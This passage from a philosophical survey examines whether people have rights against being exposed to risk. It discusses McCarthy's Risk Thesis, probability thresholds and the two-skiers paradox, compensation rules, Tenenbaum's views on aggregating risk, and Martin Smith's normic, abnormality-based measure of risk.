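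He supports both with the case of the drug taken to save a life. An absolutist could say that the owner has only a right that nobody take the drug *impermissibly*. McCarthy objects that such a right couldn't explain when taking the drug is permissible, because we would already have to know when it is permissible to know what the right is. The absolutist could instead write the exceptions into the right, so that it doesn't cover emergencies. But then the taker infringes no right, which makes it hard to explain why he owes the owner compensation.

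McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 0.1 chance of a 10-unit harm is as great a burden as a 0.01 chance of a 100-unit harm, or the certainty of a 1-unit harm. The larger the burden, the more good it takes to justify imposing it. Kagan also thinks rights theorists need a sliding scale, and points out that it need not be proportional. Twice the risk might require more or less than twice the good.

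McCarthy's scale gives plausible results for driving. He imagines a Sunday drive, taken purely for pleasure, that exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one in a million risk of death. The drive infringes Jones's right, but the pleasure justifies it. Speeding normally isn't justified, though it may be when the driver is taking a critically injured person to hospital. Some risks, such as exposing a person to high levels of radiation, are so great that no amount of good would justify them in normal circumstances. McCarthy doubts that a line between high and low risks would add anything. The drunk driver's case is also easier to handle, because she imposes a hundred times the burden for no extra good.

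McCarthy can also explain why B may not use force to stop A making toast, even though A infringes B's right. People may use proportionate force to prevent *impermissible* infringements, and making toast is a permissible one. Rudeness is often impermissible, but nobody may use force to stop it because it infringes no right. This explanation partly answers the objection that the right against A's toaster has none of the usual marks of a right. On McCarthy's view, those marks belong to unjustified infringements, so we should not expect them here.

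In the chemical case, the Risk Thesis implies that using the river infringes a million rights and using the pond infringes one. Smith takes this to reverse the verdict, but the number of infringements can't be the whole explanation. Suppose A could spread the pond's 1 in 1,000 risk over a million people, so that each bears a risk of one in a billion. The expected number of victims would still be 0.001, and it is far from obvious that A would have made matters a million times worse. Infringements have to be weighted by size before they are added up. McCarthy says only that rights "somehow aggregate", and admits that the case isn't decisive because nobody has a complete theory of aggregation. If the sum is just the expected harm, his theory comes close to an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits, except that the benefits must exceed the harms by a wide margin.

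### Whether small infringements cheapen rights

One objection is that a right counts for little if a wish for toast can override it. This is the problem of the *cheapening of rights*, for which Smith cites Song's *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* (2019).

McCarthy anticipates the worry that people will respect rights less if there are too many of them. He replies that people may currently take risks to others too lightly, especially tiny risks to very large numbers of people, so accepting the Risk Thesis might make them more careful. He also suspects that people lose respect for rights because public debate keeps adding new ones and treats each as absolute. Finally, he argues that a philosophical theory can include a right against every risk without anyone having to talk that way in public.

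These replies are mostly about the effects of believing in the right, but the cheapening objection is about what a right is, and it would still apply if the belief changed nobody's behaviour. McCarthy's better reply is that dislike of trivial infringements may be left over from the mistaken belief that rights are absolute. But Smith's principle about pleasure doesn't depend on absolutism. Thomson, who doesn't think of rights as trumps, suggests that they might still be "high cards", and a right that a slice of toast can outweigh doesn't fit that description.

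Comparing the right against risk with property rights raises a problem for both the High Risk Thesis and McCarthy. Property rights protect even trivial possessions, so stealing a hairpin infringes the owner's right as surely as stealing a car does. The High Risk Thesis therefore needs to explain why the right against risk should have a lower limit when property rights do not. But a mild wish for a hairpin doesn't make it permissible to steal one, even if the owner would hardly miss it. If small risks worked the same way, a mild wish for toast wouldn't justify imposing a small risk on others, and McCarthy would again face the problem of paralysis.

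### Intentions and reasons

Low-risk roulette is a problem for McCarthy too. On the Risk Thesis, A infringes B's right both by playing it and by making toast, so McCarthy still has to explain why only the roulette is wrong. He considers a case in which the Sunday driver gets as much pleasure from firing a gun at Jones, with a bullet in one of its million chambers, as from driving past his house. Both acts impose the same one in a million risk on Jones and give the driver the same pleasure, so the Trade-off Idea gives the same answer for both.

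McCarthy suggests that anyone who judges the two acts differently is probably responding to the agent's intentions. The roulette player intends to impose a risk, since that seems to be the point of the game, while the driver merely foresees that he will impose one. If intentions affect permissibility, they can make the infringement harder to justify. Thomson had made a similar suggestion earlier. Holm defends a variant in which the agent's reasons matter. A plays roulette partly because it endangers B, but that isn't one of his reasons for making toast.

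McCarthy turns this into another argument against the High Risk Thesis. He finds it plausible that the distinction between intending and foreseeing applies only to outcomes that people have a right against. If nobody has a right against a one in a million risk, intending to impose one makes no difference, and a defender of the High Risk Thesis can't use the player's intention to condemn him. The argument doesn't work against someone who thinks bad intentions can make an act wrong even when no right is at stake.

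Smith objects with a case in which the intention is missing. A's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on B. A wants only the toast. He has no wish to endanger B and may even regret having to do it. Smith thinks that if A accepts, his act is hardly better than if he had played for the sake of the risk. B could still use force against him, and the state could still punish him.

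Smith also reverses the case by supposing that A doesn't want toast and switches on his toaster only because it might kill B. This reflects badly on A, but Smith thinks the act is plausibly still permissible. Even if it isn't, B may not break A's fingers or smash the toaster to prevent it, and punishing A would be cruel.

One could reply that in the case of the broken toaster, A still uses the risk as a means to get toast, and that people intend their means as well as their ends. Smith isn't sure that the risk is A's means. He says that if it counts as intended there, it must also count as intended when A makes toast in the usual way. That inference seems too quick. If the person making the offer wants B to be in danger, A gets his toast only by endangering B, whereas an ordinary toaster would make toast just as well if it could never catch fire.

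A small change to the case avoids this reply. Suppose a photographer offers A toast to aim a revolver at B and pull the trigger for a picture. A must take a revolver from the pile of 100,000 and can't check whether it holds the bullet. The picture would be just as good with an empty gun, so the risk is a side effect that A merely foresees, like the risk from his toaster. Pulling the trigger still seems wrong. Smith therefore seems right that intentions don't explain most of the difference between roulette and toast, though they may explain some of it. He keeps a threshold and measures risk by how abnormal the harm would be.

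The appeal to intentions implies that an ordinary driver, who only foresees the danger, needs much less justification than someone who takes the same route hoping to hit Jones. This is plausible as a judgment about the drivers, but Jones is in equal danger from both if they drive in the same way.

### The value of the activity

Nozick offered an earlier explanation that doesn't depend on the agent's state of mind. He suggested that roulette differs from mining, running trains and driving because it has no value for society and isn't a normal or important part of people's lives.

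Smith rejects the suggestion, arguing that whether a practice is normal makes little moral difference. Making toast would still be nothing like playing roulette on a neighbour even if hardly anyone owned a toaster. And if a society made something like low-risk roulette into an important tradition, as in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*, that would not make it much better.

These examples are convincing against normality, but less so against value. One reason to care about the social value of driving is that the people it endangers also benefit from it. B may drive himself, and if not he probably relies on deliveries and ambulances. Roulette gives B nothing in return for the risk. This explains a good deal about driving, but it can't explain every permissible risk, because the only person in town with a toaster may still use it even though his neighbours get nothing from his toast. Smith's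 broken toaster also shows that the value has to belong to the general practice, because a round of roulette that earns A a slice of toast is worth exactly as much to him as making one.

### Permitting the risk and paying for it

Another response to the problem of paralysis is to let people impose risks as long as they compensate those they expose. McCarthy needs an account of compensation anyway, because he holds that infringing a right generally creates a duty to compensate. This seems to count against the Risk Thesis, since drivers don't owe money to everyone they pass.

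He considers two rules:

- **The Direct Payment Rule.** Anyone who imposes a risk must pay the person exposed for bearing it. For someone who is neutral about monetary risk, $10 compensates for a 1 in 10 chance of a harm equivalent to losing $100.
- **The Natural Lottery Rule.** Anyone who imposes a risk must pay full compensation if the harm occurs, and nothing otherwise.

McCarthy argues that a guarantee under the Natural Lottery Rule also compensates for the risk itself. The person exposed loses nothing if the harm doesn't occur and receives full compensation if it does. Either way, she ends up no worse off than if nobody had exposed her to the risk, leaving aside any fear she felt.

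The Natural Lottery Rule is also much easier to follow. With a 1 in 10,000 risk, the Direct Payment Rule requires a payment ten thousand times as often. It also requires people to find out who has exposed whom to what risk, and with what probability, whereas the Natural Lottery Rule only requires them to know who has harmed whom. McCarthy concludes that the Natural Lottery Rule governs most impositions of risk.

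For example, suppose $13 million would adequately compensate for a death. Under the Direct Payment Rule, a driver with a 1 in 13 million chance of killing someone owes one dollar for her trip, or a hundredth of a cent to each of ten thousand people. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, she owes nothing unless she hits somebody, so she is much like a driver today who carries liability insurance.

Holm concluded in 2016 that this proposal brings back the problem of paralysis. Holm says that following the Natural Lottery Rule instead of paying directly is like wanting to pay for a lottery ticket only if it wins. The comparison applies because B bears the risk, and on the Risk Thesis suffers the infringement, whether or not the harm occurs. If B should be compensated for that, the driver has to pay everyone she endangers, and she can't find ten thousand people before each trip.

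Holm also notes that nobody can compensate the dead, but sets that problem aside. It seems too serious to set aside, because McCarthy's argument requires the person exposed to end up no worse off in either outcome. A payment to B's family may be good, but if the risk kills B, it still leaves B worse off. When the risk is death, the Direct Payment Rule does better as compensation because it pays people in advance, while they can use the money, but it would also make driving impossible.

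Perry and Arthur Ripstein criticize ideas related to McCarthy's as incompatible with central features of negligence law. One difficulty is that a driver's liability for negligence generally depends on whether she took reasonable care, but her care makes no difference under the Natural Lottery Rule. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta (2005) defend McCarthy's theory against these objections and think it could also help reform the law.

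McCarthy also argues that the High Risk Thesis, unlike his own view, has trouble explaining why someone who imposes a very small risk sometimes owes compensation when the harm occurs, since the risk infringed no right. But a defender of the High Risk Thesis can say that people also have a right not to be harmed, which a driver infringes when she hits someone. McCarthy objects to a related proposal, arguing that adding a right against harm to the right against risk would make the driver pay twice. That problem arises only if both rights apply in the same case. On the High Risk Thesis, a driver who imposes a risk below *t* infringes only the right against harm, so she pays once.

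### Keeping a right against high risks only

Holm considers two ways of avoiding paralysis, setting a threshold and allowing infringements with compensation, and finds serious practical problems with each. Holm thinks that without an adequate account of the threshold, the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk. In the case of driving, a rights theorist who can't say where the threshold lies has to choose between a right that forbids nearly every trip and no right against risk at all. Holm's argument leaves open whether someone could supply such an account. Low-risk roulette suggests that the account would have to specify more than a probability.

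Steigleder tries to limit the right without a single numerical threshold. On his view, each person has a right that others impose a risk of relevant harm on her only if they have a sufficient reason, but people also have a limited right to do things that endanger others. He distinguishes *F-risks*, where a general prohibition would interfere too much with agents' freedom, from *W-risks*, where a general permission would interfere too much with the well-being of the people exposed. Each imposition of a W-risk therefore needs a sufficient reason. Careful driving would presumably count as an F-risk, while roulette and dumping chemicals would be W-risks. Saving money hardly seems a sufficient reason to poison either the pond or the river.

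This sorts the cases well, but McCarthy's complaint about rights against *impermissible* acts partly applies to it. A right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reason explains little unless we specify which reasons are sufficient. The distinction between F-risks and W-risks helps only if we can tell when a prohibition interferes "too much" without already knowing which risks are permissible.

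Song defends the threshold in a view called the *Sophisticated High-risk Thesis*. On this view, making toast and ordinary driving infringe nobody's rights, so the view avoids both paralysis and the trivializing of rights. Song adds three principles to the threshold, concerning consent, the prevention of disaster and reciprocity, and any one of them can justify a highly risky act. For instance, a patient's consent could justify a dangerous operation, and preventing a disaster could justify a reckless drive that would otherwise violate a pedestrian's right.

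These additions make the High Risk Thesis much less rigid for risks above the threshold, where the simple version seemed to forbid too much, but they don't help with risks below it. Consent, the prevention of disaster and reciprocity are reasons to permit an act that infringes a right, so they can't show that a low-risk act infringes one. A's roulette with 100,000 revolvers is still below a threshold of 1 in 500,000. So is the drunk driver's trip, unless the threshold applies to the combined risk she poses to everyone on the road, which is about 1 in 130,000.

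## Permitted acts that exceed the threshold together

Whether the drunk driver exceeds the threshold depends on whether one adds up the risks she poses to different people. A similar question arises when one agent performs several risky acts. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that a probability threshold can permit each of two acts while forbidding the agent to do both.

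Their target is absolutism, the view that some kinds of act, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. An absolutist has to say what an agent should do when she isn't sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. One answer is that the act is prohibited only if the probability that it is of that kind is above a threshold. In the killing example, this is the probability that the victim is innocent, not that he will be harmed, but the threshold works much as it does in the High Risk Thesis.

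### Two skiers

A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. He is probably doing it on purpose, though he may have no idea of the danger, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot him. Now add a second skier, who threatens ten other people. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent, and each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The argument then runs:

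1. The first skier's chance of being innocent is below 5 percent, so a marksman may shoot him, whether or not she shoots the second.
2. For the same reason, she may shoot the second, whether or not she shoots the first.
3. If she shoots both, the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, or 7.84 percent.
4. That is above 5 percent, so she may not shoot both.

But shooting both skiers means shooting one and then the other. Suppose she has already shot the first. If she may shoot the second, she can do something forbidden by taking two permitted steps. If she may not, ten people die because she shot the first skier, who had nothing to do with them.

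Step 4 has even stranger results if she learns between the shots that the first skier was innocent. The chance that the pair of shootings includes an innocent victim is then 100 percent, so a threshold applied to the pair forbids the second shot, even if she has since become certain that the second skier is a murderer.

Greater caution about each shot only raises the number of shots it takes to exceed the threshold. If each skier has a 0.1 percent chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent passes 5 percent at the 52nd skier.

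### Absolute priority and risk

Some absolutists could avoid the example because they think people may kill even an innocent person who threatens their lives. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, therefore uses criminal trials, since hardly anyone thinks courts may punish a person known to be innocent. He imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. If the threshold is 5 percent, the limit is 1 in 20,000, a far stricter standard than any real court uses. If each conviction carries that chance of error, the probability of having punished at least one innocent person still passes 5 percent after 1,026 convictions. After a million, the courts should expect to have punished about fifty innocent people.

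Huemer thinks the trouble affects every theory with *lexical priority*, meaning that one consideration outweighs any amount of another. He finds a problem with each of the three ways such a theory can treat uncertainty. If any chance of breaking the rule forbids an act, the problem of paralysis returns. For example, someone who thinks promises are absolute could never act, because any act might break a promise she has forgotten making. If an act is forbidden only when it is certain to break the rule, the rule almost never applies. The third option is a threshold, which leads to the problem in the skiers example.

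The threshold violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where doing one act makes the other inappropriate. For example, a bomb-disposal officer may be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either of two wires but set it off by cutting both, so once she has cut one, it is no longer appropriate to cut the other. The skiers are different because shooting one has no effect on the danger from the other.

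An absolutist could deny that the two shots are morally independent and say that each uses up part of a fixed allowance of risk. After shooting one skier who had a 4 percent chance of being innocent, the marksman could shoot the second only if that skier's chance of being innocent were at most about 1 percent. Huemer objects that a juror's standard of proof would then depend on past service. A jury that had never convicted anyone could convict at 95 percent certainty, while one that had already convicted a defendant with a 4 percent chance of innocence would need about 99 percent. If the allowance also covered risks that other people impose, each conviction anywhere in the country would make the next one harder to justify.

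### Testing each person's risk separately

Two replies to Jackson and Smith appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*. Hawley (2008) sides with the absolutist in *Moral absolutism defended*. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue that the threshold view escapes the dilemma if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to.

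On their view, the marksman should consider the skiers one at a time. Each can object only that he has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, which isn't enough. Nobody has a 7.84 percent chance of being innocent, so nobody can object to the pair of shootings. The same reasoning permits criminal courts, even though they are almost certain to punish somebody innocent, because each defendant's own risk can stay low.

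This removes step 4 when the risks fall on different victims, but not when they fall on the same one. Suppose a court convicts a man on two unrelated charges, with a 4 percent chance that he is innocent of each. Each risk is below the threshold, but together they give him a 7.84 percent chance of being punished for something he didn't do. Huemer makes the same general point, though he grants that such cases are rarer than ones with different victims. They are not rare among everyday risks, since a toaster endangers the same neighbours every morning and a factory pollutes the same village for decades.

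Testing each person's risk separately also raises the problem with McCarthy's pond and river again. In Huemer's version, the threshold is 10 percent, and a soldier in a just war has three ways to end it, each of which would save many times more lives than it would take. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building containing 500 people, with a 10 percent chance that all of them are innocent and a 90 percent chance that all are combatants. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Only the brother bears a risk above 10 percent, so the test forbids the soldier to shoot him but not to bomb the building or destroy a city.

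In the river case, a defender of the threshold could cite the expected harm as a reason against the act. That reason is not available in the missile case, because the missile saves more lives than it takes. The absolutist introduced the constraint to rule out killing innocent people for better results, and this version doesn't do so when the killer picks his victims by lot.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, explains why risks that are each small enough to be permissible can be wrong to impose together. He imagines a driver who learns that using his car will release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person, though each person's chance of being the victim is only about 1 in 7 billion. The driver may not drive to the shops for running shoes, even though he could permissibly impose a risk that small on a passenger. Tenenbaum argues that risking a wrong is bad because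 of the wrong it might lead to. The driver can foresee that someone will almost certainly die, and that whoever dies will have a claim against him.

### Knowledge, or a price for the risk

Another way to stop the risks from adding up is to remove probabilities from the rule. According to Tenenbaum, Yoaav Isaacs proposed in 2014 that deontologists base duty on what the agent knows. Tenenbaum considers a rule that permits killing an attacker in self-defence only if one knows that he is a culpable aggressor. A person who knows this about each of two attackers may kill both, since the rule has no probabilities to combine. If the marksman has a 4 percent doubt about each skier, she presumably doesn't know that either is guilty, so she may shoot neither.

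Tenenbaum acknowledges that a weaker form of the problem remains. A soldier might know, each time he fires, that his target is a culpable aggressor. He might also know before the war that he will probably make a mistake if it lasts long enough. He is permitted to take each shot, but the rule seems to forbid him to join the war if he considers it as a whole.

Huemer would give up absolute priority and, much as McCarthy does with rights, multiply a wrong's probability by *W*, the weight it would have if it were certain. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 50 lives. A 4 percent chance of killing one then counts as much as failing to save two lives. Shooting a skier saves ten, so the marksman may shoot. Shooting both skiers doubles the benefit along with the risk, to twenty lives against four, so she may shoot both.

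She should still hold her fire above some probability, but that probability depends on how many people she can save. It is 20 percent in this case, and would be 2 percent if the avalanche threatened only one person. In effect, Huemer has replaced a limit on probability with a limit on the expected number of innocent people killed for each life saved. That number is 0.004 for either shot and for both together, so the limit gives the same answer however the shots are grouped.

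Absolutists can't recover their view by making *W* very large. If killing an innocent person were as bad as losing a million lives, a 4 percent chance of doing so would count as 40,000 lives, and the marksman would have to let nearly any avalanche fall. Huemer doubts that any evidence for absolutism favors it over a moderate view on which rights give way only in extreme circumstances.

Tenenbaum objects to the multiplication itself. It makes sense if the aim is to produce as much of some value as possible, but the deontologists he defends have no such aim. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that a 10 percent risk of saying something false is a tenth as disrespectful. He also describes a boater who can reach only one of two bays, each with three people drowning. She has a 98 percent chance of arriving in time if she goes right and a 97 percent chance if she goes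 left. Tenenbaum thinks she may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, although the expected number of lives saved is 0.03 higher if she goes right. With twenty people in each bay, the difference would be 0.2, but he thinks tossing a coin would be just as acceptable.

The boat case shows that something besides expected lives matters. But a defender of multiplication could also give weight to fairness, and when more people are drowning, there are more people to treat fairly. Tenenbaum's other main example is at least as serious a problem for thresholds. Suppose it is wrong to shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running towards the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre further from the bystander lowers the risk slightly, but that hardly seems enough to make the shot permissible. Any exact threshold implies that a change that small is sometimes enough.

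His alternative is to treat killing, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk as different kinds of act, with vague boundaries between them. This accounts for the bystander, but it also means that many acts of the trivial kind can add up to one of the serious kind.

### From one trip to a company's output

Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong although each act in it is permissible, and he counts it as an advantage of his view that it allows this. He imagines bringing his dog to work at a large company where one colleague, he doesn't know who, is allergic to dogs. She would react only if she were stuck in a lift with the dog for a long time, so an occasional ride is permissible. Then he becomes the lift operator and rides with the dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but the total risk to her is now significant. If she had fallen ill after an occasional ride,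 he could have called it a tragic coincidence, but he can't say that if she falls ill while he is the lift operator.

He seems right about the dog, but anyone who wants a numerical threshold has to say which series of acts to test against it. For example, a van driver might cover 100 miles on each of 250 working days a year. The figures below use NHTSA's average rate for 2024 and count deaths outside the driver's own vehicle, including some that other drivers caused.

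| What is tested | Distance | Chance of at least one such death |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery | 10 miles | 1 in 13 million |
| One working day | 100 miles | 1 in 1.3 million |
| One driver's year | 25,000 miles | 1 in 5,100 |
| A career of thirty years | 750,000 miles | 1 in 170 |
| A company with 1,000 such drivers, one year | 25 million miles | 1 in 5.6 |

At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the driver may work for a year but not for a whole career. The company's chance of killing someone in a year is slightly higher than the chance that ordinary Russian roulette kills its victim, so any threshold that rules out roulette also rules out a year of the company's deliveries. Yet the driving itself is the same in every row.

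Testing each person's risk separately, as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch propose, makes the numbers much smaller, but somebody still has to choose the period over which to add up each person's risk. If the company works in a city of 500,000 people and the risk falls evenly on them, each resident has about a 1 in 2.6 million chance of being killed in a year. That is below the threshold of 1 in 500,000, but each resident's total risk passes it in the sixth year.

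### Rules for choosing the unit

A simple rule is to apply the threshold to each decision a person actually faces. The driver is deciding whether to make this delivery, while the company's directors are deciding whether to run a thousand vans. The rule also works for the skiers if they appear an hour apart and the marksman has to decide about each as he arrives. But a person can stay below any threshold by splitting the risk into enough separate decisions. Suppose A plays low-risk roulette with his 100,000 revolvers, putting the gun back and choosing again each time. Each pull has a 1 in 600,000 chance of shooting B. If A makes a fresh decision before every pull, he never exceeds the threshold of 1 in 500,000, though after about 416,000 pulls B is as likely as not to have been shot.

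Testing the agent's plan would count A as acting wrongly if he intended from the start to continue, and would distinguish the lift operator from someone who brings a dog in once. But the test is too lenient on people who don't plan. If two people drove the same distance in the same way for thirty years, one as a chosen career and the other while drifting from job to job, it would be odd if only the first had done wrong. Tenenbaum likewise calls it absurd that a soldier should be permitted to go to war if he doesn't think about its combined effects, but forbidden if he does.

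A better version counts everything the agent knows, or should know, that she is going to do. Tenenbaum holds something close to this, since he denies that a person who knows she will repeat an act may insist on taking the short view. On this version, A acts wrongly after his first few hundred mornings of roulette, whatever he tells himself about each one. But it still doesn't fix a period. Tenenbaum describes someone who would cycle to a single concert but not to a job at the same venue every day for ten years, because the total risk of an accident is too high. He thinks this is rational, and that the cyclist can make a few exceptions to his policy. He doesn't say how many exceptions would be too many, which is natural if the boundary is vague, but a threshold was supposed to supply a number.

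The cycling case also may not extend to risks imposed on other people. The cyclist gets ten years of convenience in return for ten years of risk, so an expected utility theorist will say that if one ride is worth it, all of them are. The allergic colleague gets nothing from the dog to offset the risks to her, so adding them up seems more appropriate than adding up the cyclist's.

A third possibility is to apply the threshold to the policy an act belongs to, such as convicting defendants at a certain standard of proof or delivering goods by van. This suits courts, regulators and companies, which choose policies, and it is harder to evade. If the van company replaced its staff with a thousand self-employed drivers, each would be responsible for only a thousandth of the distance, but the policy and the danger would be the same. Likewise, a firm that releases a series of drugs or AI models could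 not assess each release in isolation.

But policies have no natural size either. The policy tested could be driving to work, driving in general, or all motor transport. If the test is the probability that the policy will harm anyone at all, the result depends on how many people the policy covers. A 5 percent limit would permit Huemer's very cautious courts in a town that convicts 1,000 people over the whole life of its courts, but not in one that convicts 1,100, although defendants are equally safe in both. To avoid penalizing large towns, the limit has to apply to a rate, such as the risk per defendant or per resident per year.

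## Measuring risk by abnormality or knowledge instead of probability

Deciding which risks to add together is hard because probabilities accumulate. Two proposals keep a threshold but apply it to something other than probability. One ranks harms by how abnormal they would be, and the other is based on whether the agent knows that her act will harm nobody.

### Harm that needs no special explanation

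*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2020) proposed measuring risk by abnormality, and Martin Smith has since based a right against risk on this measure. The less special explanation a harm would need beyond the act itself, the higher its *normic risk*.

An event is abnormal if it needs more explanation than the alternatives would, so a rare event can still be normal. Smith contrasts a bus ride with a hand of poker. If a ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown or a diversion. If your opponent's cards beat your three of a kind, you were unlucky, but nothing went wrong. Similarly, some set of numbers has to win the lottery, and the winning set needs no more explanation than any other would have.

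To turn this into a measure, Smith ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. The most normal worlds get rank 0, the next most normal rank 1, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which the agent performs the act. If the difference is 0, the harm is one of the act's normal outcomes, and its normic risk is as high as it can be.

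When A plays roulette with 100,000 revolvers, the bullet is in one of 600,000 chambers, and no chamber is a more normal place for it than another. So the bullet is under the hammer in some of the most normal worlds in which A pulls the trigger, and B's death has an abnormality of 0. Adding revolvers would make the death less probable but no more abnormal.

Several things have to go wrong for A's toast to kill B. A fault in the toaster or the wiring has to start a fire, and the fire has to take hold, perhaps because of a gas leak or something flammable nearby. A has to fail to put it out or raise the alarm, perhaps because he is asleep or has left the house. None of this happens in the most normal worlds in which A makes toast, so B's death would be highly abnormal.

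The *Normic High Risk Thesis* is the claim that people have a right that others not impose a high normic risk of harm on them. In symbols, with ab for abnormality:

Act *a* infringes a right of person *i* if ab(*a* harms *i* | *a*) < *t*.

Here *t* is a degree of abnormality, and the inequality is the reverse of the one for probability because low abnormality means high risk. With a suitable *t*, A infringes B's right when he plays roulette, no matter how many revolvers he has, but not when he makes toast. The thesis also covers the case where A pulls the trigger for the photographer, since it doesn't depend on his intentions.

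Smith still accepts probability as one measure of risk. Doubling the number of revolvers halves the risk to B in one ordinary sense, which is why roulette with many revolvers may be less bad than roulette with one. But if the risk from roulette keeps halving, it must eventually fall below the risk from a toaster, so no single measure could halve in this way and always rank roulette as the greater risk. He therefore thinks that people use two concepts of risk, and that the right against risk concerns the normic one.

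It is less clear why abnormality should matter, and Smith offers only a tentative answer based on responsibility. If A's toaster killed B, part of the explanation would be a fault that A neither knew about nor controlled, so A would not be fully responsible. If A shot B in a game of Russian roulette, A would be fully responsible, even if the odds against the gun firing were a billion to one. This answer seems right about the two cases but is less convincing when the agent can foresee that something abnormal will probably happen.

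### Why risk cannot be distributed

Abnormality behaves differently from probability because of its rule for "or". Explaining why C or D came to harm only requires explaining whichever harm needs less explanation, so if harm to C has an abnormality of 3 and harm to D has an abnormality of 5, harm to C or D has an abnormality of 3. Adding more people doesn't make it any more normal that somebody comes to harm, unless harm to one of them is less abnormal than harm to C.

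A distributed risk, low for each person but high for the group, therefore can't arise:

1. Suppose there is a high normic risk that a chemical will harm someone downstream. Then it harms somebody in some fairly normal world.
2. In that world, the victim is a particular person, say C.
3. So it harms C in a fairly normal world, which means that C is at high normic risk.
4. If everyone downstream is equally exposed, everyone is at high normic risk.

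This gives Smith a natural account of the pond and river cases. Suppose the amount of chemical that reaches each person varies, and only the highest amounts do harm. Nothing special has to happen for a given person to receive one of those amounts, so dumping the chemical in the river is like playing roulette with a million people. It infringes a million rights, while using the pond infringes one.

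The rule for "or" also makes the choice of unit less important. If a van company's trips are all alike, a fatal crash during one delivery, one driver's career or one year of the company's work would be equally abnormal, so splitting the work into smaller decisions does not lower the normic risk.

But the reasoning about the river may imply that too many ordinary acts infringe people's rights. A car's exhaust also reaches everyone in the street in varying amounts, and breathing it could trigger somebody's asthma. If nothing special has to happen for Jones to breathe it, the driver infringes his right even if her brakes are good. The same goes for anyone who comes to work with a cold. Smith could reply that small doses kill only people with some unusual vulnerability, and that this vulnerability needs an explanation. However, the same may be true of many people downstream, so he would need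 to show that the reply doesn't also excuse dumping the chemical.

### The fenced river

Smith then changes the case so that a high fence runs along the river, the land is private and trespassers face prosecution. If the chemical harmed someone, people would ask how the victim got past the fence and why they were willing to trespass. To keep the probabilities the same, Smith supposes that the chemical is more likely to harm anyone who touches the water, or that more people live downstream.

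Harm to any given person is now abnormal, and so is harm to anyone at all. If such harm is abnormal enough, dumping the chemical in the river infringes no rights, while dumping it in the pond still infringes B's. Other things equal, A should then use the river, even though he has a 63 percent chance of harming somebody there and only a 0.1 percent chance at the pond.

Smith accepts this result. He could avoid it by raising *t*, so that even very abnormal harms infringe rights, but more and more everyday acts would infringe rights too. He suggests that those who think the river is always worse should look for a reason other than individual rights, such as expected harm. He doesn't want expected harm to settle everything, though, because roulette with enough revolvers would then be better than making toast.

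A defender of the probability threshold can give the same answer about the original river, so Smith has an advantage only when there is no fence. Smith also says that A wouldn't be fully responsible for harm to a trespasser, because the trespasser's own actions contributed to it. That is reasonable if A has no idea that anyone will climb the fence. But if A knows that somebody, perhaps a child, probably will, the trespass seems a poor excuse for poisoning the water.

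The problem also arises when only one person is at risk. In an example that Smith leaves unsolved, an earthquake has damaged a building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any one fails. Engineers have tested every support, so the failure of any one would be abnormal, and the roof's collapse would be no less abnormal than that. But if each support has an independent 3 percent chance of failing, the roof has a 46 percent chance of collapsing, and anyone who moved a tenant in would surely wrong her.

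Smith mentions that one could accept both High Risk Theses, so that a high risk of either kind infringes a right. He thinks combining the two measures wouldn't help with decisions about what to ignore, because an agent could list the failure of each support as a separate outcome with a low probability. Rights don't raise this difficulty, because the relevant outcome is harm to the tenant, and its probability stays the same however the agent lists the ways it could happen. Accepting both theses therefore seems to solve the roof problem. It doesn't help with the fenced river, where each person's probability of harm is still one in a million.

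Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson also criticise the normic account on the ground that risks add up. Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* by reinterpreting the account's notion of maximal risk, which he thinks avoids their criticisms to some extent. He also argues that their own theory is so close to the probabilistic one that it may have the same faults.

### What an agent may ignore

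Smith's matching decision theory uses abnormality to decide which outcomes an agent may ignore, and probability to weight the rest. This improves in some ways on a de minimis rule based on probability. If someone will die when a particular ticket wins a fair lottery, the agent may never ignore that death, because some ticket has to win and any ticket's winning would be equally normal. If releasing asbestos is not abnormal enough to ignore, she can't justify ignoring it by listing blue and brown asbestos as separate outcomes. Describing outcomes in more detail can still change the theory's answer, but Smith proves that beyond a certain point further detail makes no difference.

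Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson. The first is their earlier one about the playground paints, with the child's condition now abnormal as well as rare. Smith's theory permits the committee to choose the dangerous paint even if the safe one costs no more. Smith says that one could accept this, or let ordinary expected utility break ties. As with tail discounting, breaking ties makes no difference if the safe paint costs a penny more. The theory allows the committee to consider every risk and pay the extra penny, but doesn't require it to.

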